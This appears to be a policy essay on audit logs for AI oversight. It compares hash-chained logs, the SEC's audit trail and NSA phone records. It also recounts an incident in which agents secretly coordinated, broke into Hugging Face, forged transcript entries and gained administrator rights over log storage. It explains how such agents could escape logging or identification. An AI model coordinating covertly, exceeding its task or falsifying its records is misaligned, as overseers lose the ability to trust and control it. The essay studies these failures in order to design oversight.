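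Internal use may involve no customer or invoice to check the log against, and cloud providers' computing records are too coarse to reveal a small omission. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, each able to produce 1,000 tokens a second, and an inspector can reconcile the log with the computing bill to within 5%. The unexplained 5,000 chips could run 50,000 agents, each producing 100 tokens a second. These numbers are invented, and the speed of real chips varies a lot with the model and the length of the text. Still, an inspector might notice if the log left out a whole data centre but not if it left out a thousand agents.

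An agent that acts outside the company leaves records with the operators of the systems it uses, such as the calendar service in the mortgage example. These records are valuable because the developer doesn't control them, but an agent evading detection won't attach an identifier to its requests.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident relies on a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short string called a fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing even one letter produces a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to create a second text with the same fingerprint.

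Here is a log with three entries. Real fingerprints are much longer than these invented ones.

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, research agent started | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:05, agent given full access to the code store | 7c1e | b42d |
| 3 | 09:20, agent's access withdrawn | b42d | 19fa |

1. The logging software runs entry 1 through the hash function and gets 7c1e.
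2. It adds 7c1e to the text of entry 2, runs them through together and gets b42d.
3. It adds b42d to the text of entry 3 and gets 19fa, which therefore depends on every word of all three entries.
4. The developer sends 19fa to an outsider, such as an auditor, who writes down the time and the number of entries.

A week later, someone at the company changes "full access" to "read-only access" in entry 2. The entry now produces the fingerprint e803, which doesn't match the b42d stored in entry 3. The person can fix this by replacing b42d with e803 and recalculating entry 3's fingerprint, which becomes 55d0. An inspector who had only the log would then find nothing wrong with it, but the auditor has 19fa on file and the log now ends in 55d0. Deleting an entry would cause the same mismatch.

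The auditor learns nothing about the agent from the fingerprint 19fa, so the developer gives away no secrets. A year of hourly fingerprints made with SHA-256, a common function, takes up less than 300 kilobytes. The developer can still rewrite whatever it has logged since the last fingerprint, so taking fingerprints hourly instead of daily cuts the period open to tampering from a day to an hour.

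The method works with deletion rules. The developer can store conversations separately and put only their fingerprints in the chain. After the developer deletes a conversation, an inspector can still verify that the log once had an entry in that position, although nobody can recover the text.

These safeguards don't help if an entry was wrong or missing from the start. If the software failed to record that the agent received access at 09:05, the log would have two entries and a valid chain. If it wrongly recorded the access as "read-only", the chain would preserve the error. A rule requiring an entry every minute would reveal that the logger had stopped, but not that it had skipped an event.

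Web browsers offer one way to discourage omissions. Chrome generally rejects a public website's security certificate unless it comes with evidence that public logs have received it, so a company that issues certificates has little to gain by skipping the logs. A bank's software could similarly reject any model answer that arrived without a receipt from the log's operator. Inside a developer, the system that lets agents use tools could require a receipt before each action. But the developer would control that system, and the agents might find a way around it.

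### What investigators received after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then helped break into the AI platform Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored. Two staff members of METR, the evaluator later involved in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, investigated with a contractor from another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

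OpenAI chose the records that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning, and part of the agents' message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million message entries from the main board, most of which were fragments of files. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

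To estimate how much they were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI found six with a more careful search, then repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts.

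| | Earlier set | Final set |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300, including the earlier ones |
| How OpenAI selected them | By searching for signs of the break-in | By adding every transcript that matched a simple search for the message board |
| Estimated coverage | About 30% of messages about the attack | A little over 90% of activity on the board |

With the final set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 new random messages to the exact action that produced them and six more to a particular agent or its software, leaving one whose source they could not identify. Because the sample is small, the true share of untraceable messages could be several times higher than 1%, but it is very unlikely to be near 70%.

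The CAT's processor runs much the same check on records from two brokers, but here both records came from one company. The check worked because separate systems had stored the messages and the transcripts. The case also suggests that an overseer should be wary of any selection of records that a developer makes, even in good faith. Searching for signs of a break-in was a sensible way to find relevant transcripts, but it missed most of the activity.

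The final set also had gaps. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment had been reset to an earlier state. Some agents had also communicated in places that the main board didn't cover. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators worked out when each action occurred from moments when an agent saw the current time. They checked this method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

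At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues saw only small, obvious tests of this trick, which seemed meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. A hash chain would not have detected these entries because they were already false when the system recorded them.

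OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had obtained administrator rights on the computers that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered, but they could not prove it. They could have checked if OpenAI had been sending hourly fingerprints of the board to an outside party.

Even if the records were complete, the three investigators couldn't have read them all themselves, because there were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The assistants made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data in an early chart, and often interpreted the attackers' actions too charitably. The investigators found no sign that the assistants had lied to them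 but weren't confident they would have noticed.

They could still say roughly how many agents took part, when they joined and how the agents divided the work. They found that nearly all the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task but joined in anyway. It would have been very hard to learn this from Hugging Face's records alone. The transcripts also matched Hugging Face's account by showing that the agents lost access on July 13, when the company reported cutting them off.

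OpenAI limited the investigation's questions as well as its records. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, so it left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from research use. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They admitted that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stood by their findings.

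An outside operator with its own copy of the transcripts could have run the broad search on the first day, rather than on the third visit in mid-August. But that copy would have had the same false commands and gaps as OpenAI's, because the same software would have written both. To make those errors detectable, a developer would need a separate system, beyond the reach of the agents and the team running them, that records what its computers actually ran. The operator could then compare that record with the transcripts, much as the CAT's processor compares Broker A's reports with Broker B's.

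## Whether the records must be copied to a central store

METR's investigators depended on OpenAI for every transcript they read, because nobody outside the company held a copy. One remedy is to make developers copy all their records to the operator as they write them. Another is to leave the records with the developers and give the operator a right to demand them. A consortium or an independent body could run either design. US securities regulators run both, with the CAT as the central copy and the electronic blue sheets (EBS) as the request system. Since 2020 they have been moving customers' identities out of the CAT and relying on EBS instead.

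### How a blue-sheet request works

Under the blue sheet system, named for the blue paper on which regulators once sent brokers their questions, a broker keeps its own records and sends data only when a regulator asks about trading in a particular security over particular dates. The request usually arrives through a FINRA web portal, and the broker has ten business days to return a file in a fixed format. The SEC requires the file to include the security, date, price and amount of each trade, the account number and where the trade took place. For a customer's trade, the broker adds the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer, and the date the account was opened.

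These fields suit an insider-trading case. If a company's shares jump on news of a takeover, the SEC can ask brokers to identify customers who bought them in the previous two weeks. One buyer might have opened an account nine days before the announcement and work for the law firm that drafted the deal. The SEC can find this person without a central database, and brokers don't have to send it the records of people who traded other securities.

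EBS misses cancelled orders because its format covers only completed transactions. Brokers do keep records of cancelled orders, and regulators can request them by email, but someone then has to combine the different firms' replies. So the gap comes mainly from the format, not from leaving the records with brokers. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by requesting only conversations in which the model answered, which would leave out its refusals.

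Leaving records with separate firms also makes it harder to detect activity spread across them. SEC rules require anyone who trades two million shares in a day to register as a large trader, and brokers are supposed to watch for customers who haven't. A customer who trades 800,000 shares at each of three brokers has passed the threshold, but no single broker can see it. One group told the SEC that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a central database of trading records, could easily find such people.

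Scattered records aren't necessarily safe, either. The Financial Information Forum, whose members include brokers and exchanges, told the SEC that one EBS reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. Each reply also gives the SEC a new copy of the records, with names attached to the trades. At more than 5,000 requests a year, the SEC could gradually accumulate a large but incomplete central store without anyone having planned it.

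### How the CAT gave up its customers' names

The original plan for the CAT put the identities of millions of investors in the same system as their orders, though in a separate part of it. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) describes how the agency retreated from this in three steps.

| Date | What brokers no longer had to send |
|---|---|
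| March 2020 | Individuals' social security and taxpayer numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of individuals with a US social security or taxpayer number |
| January 2026 | Names, addresses and birth years of all other customers, including foreigners, and the tax numbers of companies |

The first two steps were exemptions, which the January amendment wrote into the CAT's plan.

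In 2012 the SEC thought that having customers' details on hand would help regulators identify suspects faster. By 2025 it had decided that the central copy of the names, which mainly saved investigators some time, was no longer worth the risk of a breach. Hackers had become more sophisticated, and regulators could get a name fairly efficiently by asking the broker.

The CAT can still follow one person across several brokers, because it kept a code for each customer:

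1. Each broker runs the customer's social security number through a program that turns it into an interim value.
2. The broker sends this value to an isolated part of the CAT, separately from the customer's other information.
3. The isolated system transforms the value again to produce the customer's code, which the broker never sees.
4. The CAT links the code to the labels that brokers use for the customer's accounts, and so to the orders from those accounts.

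For example, a customer might have an account labelled K7 at one broker and another labelled M22 at a second broker, both linked to the code 5591. An investigator who sees big buy orders cancelled in M22 just after a sale in K7 can tell from the code that the same customer did both. She needs the customer's name only after that, and she can ask either broker for it.

That last step is clumsy because EBS has no field for labels such as K7 and brokers don't know the codes, so the investigator has to make a manual request. SIFMA wants to replace EBS for shares and options with a secure central system for sending such requests, according to PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups*. The codes also work less well for foreigners, who may end up with two if they show a passport to one broker and a national identity card to another.

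### The privacy objections

The American Securities Association, which represents brokers and financial advisers, thinks the SEC should abolish the code as well. It argues that a permanent identifier lets the government track people who have done nothing wrong, and that this violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. According to PLANADVISER, the association says regulators could do their job with orders tied to each broker's own account labels, and ask brokers about particular accounts when they have a reason.

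This would work for an investigation of a single account. But K7 and M22 would look like two unrelated customers without the code 5591. An investigator could ask both brokers for names, but would first have to pick those two accounts out of all the others that traded the share that day. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC that exchanges need the codes to police their markets, and that brokers would face more blue-sheet requests without them. Abolishing the codes could therefore lead regulators to collect more names, many of them belonging to innocent people.

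Investors have also challenged the SEC's authority to make the SROs build and run the CAT at all, in *Davidson v. Atkins*, a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas. In February 2026 the court granted the SEC's request to keep the case on hold until July 15. The constitutional question is difficult. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no protected privacy interest in the numbers they dial, because they share those numbers with the phone company. But in 2018 it generally required a warrant for records of where a person's mobile phone had been, partly because those records reveal so much about the person's life.

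The SEC answers the privacy objections by saying that the CAT no longer collects names and that officials may search it only for regulatory purposes. The rules also require the system to log its users' activity. Yet in April the SEC asked the public how to stop a "bad actor" on its own staff or at an SRO from monitoring someone out of personal or political animus, so it evidently didn't think the existing controls had settled the matter.

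A later SEC could also start requiring the names again. In February three senior Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) recommended that the agency put its limits on personal data into a rule. In June the committee advanced a bill that would forbid the SEC to require such data for the CAT, and a statute would be harder to reverse than a rule. People who accept a central AI log because it excludes their conversations would have good reason to want that exclusion written into law.

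### The SEC's data lapse

On May 10, 2025, an image from inside an active SEC investigation appeared on X. According to a summary the SEC's inspector general published on July 15, 2026, an SEC employee working from home had opened the enforcement division's case-management system and looked at an investigation she had no need to know about. She let her adult son see it to prove that the SEC was investigating a particular matter, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026). He photographed the system, posted one of the pictures, and sent others privately, including one with the contact details of an SEC employee on the case.

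The employee, who has since retired, looked at the case more than once and also opened a related one. Federal prosecutors declined to charge her or her son. Randall (2026) reports in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor* that she had left the room when her son looked at the screen.

Although the leak didn't involve the CAT, the American Securities Association cited it as evidence that a breach is inevitable when thousands of people can reach sensitive data, and pointed out that the CAT must be able to handle at least 3,000 users at once. The argument is reasonable as it applies to insiders, because encryption can't stop an employee with a valid login from showing someone her screen. But a similar photograph of the CAT in 2026 would have been much less harmful, because the names had been removed and it would have shown orders and codes.

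An earlier audit by the inspector general is more directly relevant. It found an "elevated" risk of CAT data leaking from the SEC, where more than 200 staff had access, Gillison reported for Reuters in 2025. Between January 2023 and August 2024, the agency had no way to monitor and block emails containing CAT data. The SEC accepted all the recommendations and said it had since adopted stronger controls. Records can leak after a regulator downloads them, even if the operator has secured its own database well.

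### When the phone companies took custody

The closest precedent for moving records out of a government store involves records of Americans' phone calls, which the NSA began collecting in bulk from phone companies after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The records showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. Its analysts could start from a number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism, find every number in contact with it, and repeat the search on the results twice more.

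If each phone number is in contact with 40 others, three steps reach about 65,000 numbers. In January 2014, President Obama cut the limit from three steps to two, which would reach about 1,600.

The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. In the debate that followed, there were arguments for each possible holder of the records.

| Holder | For | Against |
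|---|---|---|
| The NSA | It could search every company's records at once, without revealing its suspicions | The government held records on millions of people it had no reason to suspect |
| The phone companies | They already kept call records for their own business | They kept them for different periods, and didn't want a duty to keep them longer |
| A private third party | It would stand between the government and the records | It would be one more organisation to pay, secure and supervise |

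Obama was sceptical of the third option, a private body with a single database, because he thought it would essentially be doing a government job at greater expense and perhaps with less accountability. The same concern applies to a non-profit that holds AI logs, unless the law that creates it specifies who supervises it.

The NSA's record weakened the case for leaving the data with the agency. In 2009 it had admitted to the court supervising the programme that it was checking incoming calls against a list of about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the required standard of suspicion. The agency held the data, and its software didn't apply that standard.

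In the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, Congress chose to leave call records with the phone companies. The NSA had to get a court's approval for each starting point, such as a phone number, and then ask the companies for records of calls within two steps of it. The NSA stopped bulk collection that November. The Act did not require the companies to keep any additional records.

The new system was narrower but still collected many records. In 2017 the NSA had court orders for 40 targets and received about 534 million call records, counting duplicates, or more than 13 million per target. A regulator that requests records can still collect a huge number if its requests cover everyone a suspect has dealt with.

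In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the call records it had received since 2015, because some companies had sent records it had no authority to receive and it couldn't separate these from the rest. More unauthorised records arrived that October, and the NSA shut the programme down in early 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, later reported that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. The legal authority for the programme lapsed in March 2020.

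This failure shows that companies need to build and test the systems they use to answer requests as carefully as an operator would build a database. Brokers learn of their errors from the CAT the next day, whereas the NSA collected records for years before it discovered how serious the problem was. The failure doesn't show that the NSA should have kept the records. The same board had found in 2014 that the bulk programme had made no concrete difference to the outcome of any terrorism investigation the board reviewed.

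### Conversations are different

The NSA's phone records contained only metadata. A usage log with full text is more like a recording of the calls. The text itself can identify people, so an operator couldn't protect them just by removing names, as the CAT did.

Leaving the text with developers avoids creating one very large store, but it doesn't keep conversations private. A May 2025 preservation order in the New York Times copyright case required OpenAI to keep conversations from free and paid personal accounts and much of its business traffic, though not from ChatGPT Enterprise. One user tried to intervene, calling the order a mass surveillance programme. The magistrate judge refused, saying that a private company was keeping the data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit.

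In November 2025 she went further and ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The lawyers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced newspaper articles. The users whose conversations were in the sample were not suspected of anything and had no part in the dispute.

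Who holds the records therefore mostly determines who receives the court order. Requiring developers to keep conversations for six months would make this problem worse by giving divorce lawyers, employers and police more text to demand. Legislators could limit the damage by making text that a developer keeps only because of this requirement available solely for AI oversight. US law already protects census answers in this way, and even a court can't normally demand them.

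### Splitting the metadata from the text

A regulator doesn't have to choose one design for the whole usage log. Developers could send the metadata to the operator and keep the text themselves. For each conversation, the operator would hold:

- the time, the length and the version of the model
- a coded identifier for the account
- the tools the model used, such as a web browser or a program for running code
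- any warnings from the developer's filters
- a fingerprint of the text, so that a later change would be detectable

The code could be created in two stages, as the CAT's is, so that neither the developer nor the operator, acting alone, could easily identify a person from it. But it would be less reliable than the CAT's, because AI companies often have only an email address or a phone number to build it from.

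The developer would keep the text and have a duty to preserve it. If the operator found something suspicious in the metadata, it could tell the developer to stop routinely deleting a particular account's conversations, but it wouldn't see them yet. American investigators can already do this with email, by requiring a provider to preserve an account for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they seek permission to read it.

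An investigator who wanted to read the text would apply to a judge or an independent adjudicator. The application would name the accounts and dates and say what harm the conversations might help to explain. The developer would then hand over only those conversations. In an emergency, such as an attack in progress, the developer could hand them over at once, and the judge or adjudicator could review the decision the next day. The developer should also have to tell users that someone has read their conversations, once telling them would no longer harm the investigation.

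Metadata is revealing too. An official who sees that someone had a long conversation with a counselling service at 3 a.m. learns a good deal about that person without reading the text. The operator should therefore delete routine metadata after a fixed period and require a reason for each search. It would also help to omit the name of the business whose software the person was using, unless an investigator needs it.

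The split suits usage logs much better than internal-use logs. A preservation notice does little harm when the suspect is a customer, but it would warn a developer that was itself under investigation. The main obstacle to copying internal-use logs is the developer's trade secrets rather than users' privacy. To protect those secrets, the developer could send the operator an encrypted copy every hour, with the adjudicator holding the key. The operator couldn't read the log without approval, and the developer wouldn't know when somebody had opened it.

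### The hospital case

Take the extortionist who spread his preparations over five developers' models in one week. On a Monday some weeks later, his program locks the hospital's files. Investigators have the email that he sent to the IT staff, which one of the models had drafted. With the split design, the investigation might go like this:

1. On Monday afternoon, the adjudicator lets the investigators ask all five developers to search their stored text for two unusual sentences from the email. Each developer searches its own log.
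2. On Tuesday, the fourth developer reports a match and supplies the account's label, but not the conversation.
3. The operator looks up the label and finds the same person's code at the other four developers. It sends all five a preservation notice within the hour.
4. On Wednesday, the adjudicator approves the release of that week's conversations and the account holder's details. The operator checks the text against the fingerprints it already holds.

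By Wednesday evening the investigators can read the whole plan, and they haven't read anybody else's conversations.

The investigators could have done nearly as well without the central metadata. The fourth developer could have given them the man's phone number, and they could have asked the other four about it. With only five companies involved, this might have taken an extra day or two. The metadata would save more time if he had used an agent that worked through dozens of services. The investigators could also use it to check whether a developer had returned only four of six conversations.

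The split design does much worse if he used a different phone number at each company. The search would still find the draft email, but the operator would have no code linking it to the other accounts. The investigators could ask for every conversation that mentioned the hospital's scheduling software, but they might receive 2,000, nearly all from people who use it at work. With a central copy of the text, an analyst could compare conversations from all five companies and look for similar phrasing or a matching sequence of times. This advantage requires storing everyone's conversations centrally in case one of them matters.

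A central copy might also let the operator spot the extortionist before the attack. The split design almost certainly would not, because his metadata would look ordinary. But if 100 million people used the five services that week and a program wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of them, the operator would have 1,000 innocent people on its list as well as him. Its staff would have to read all those people's conversations to find his, and do the same again the following week.
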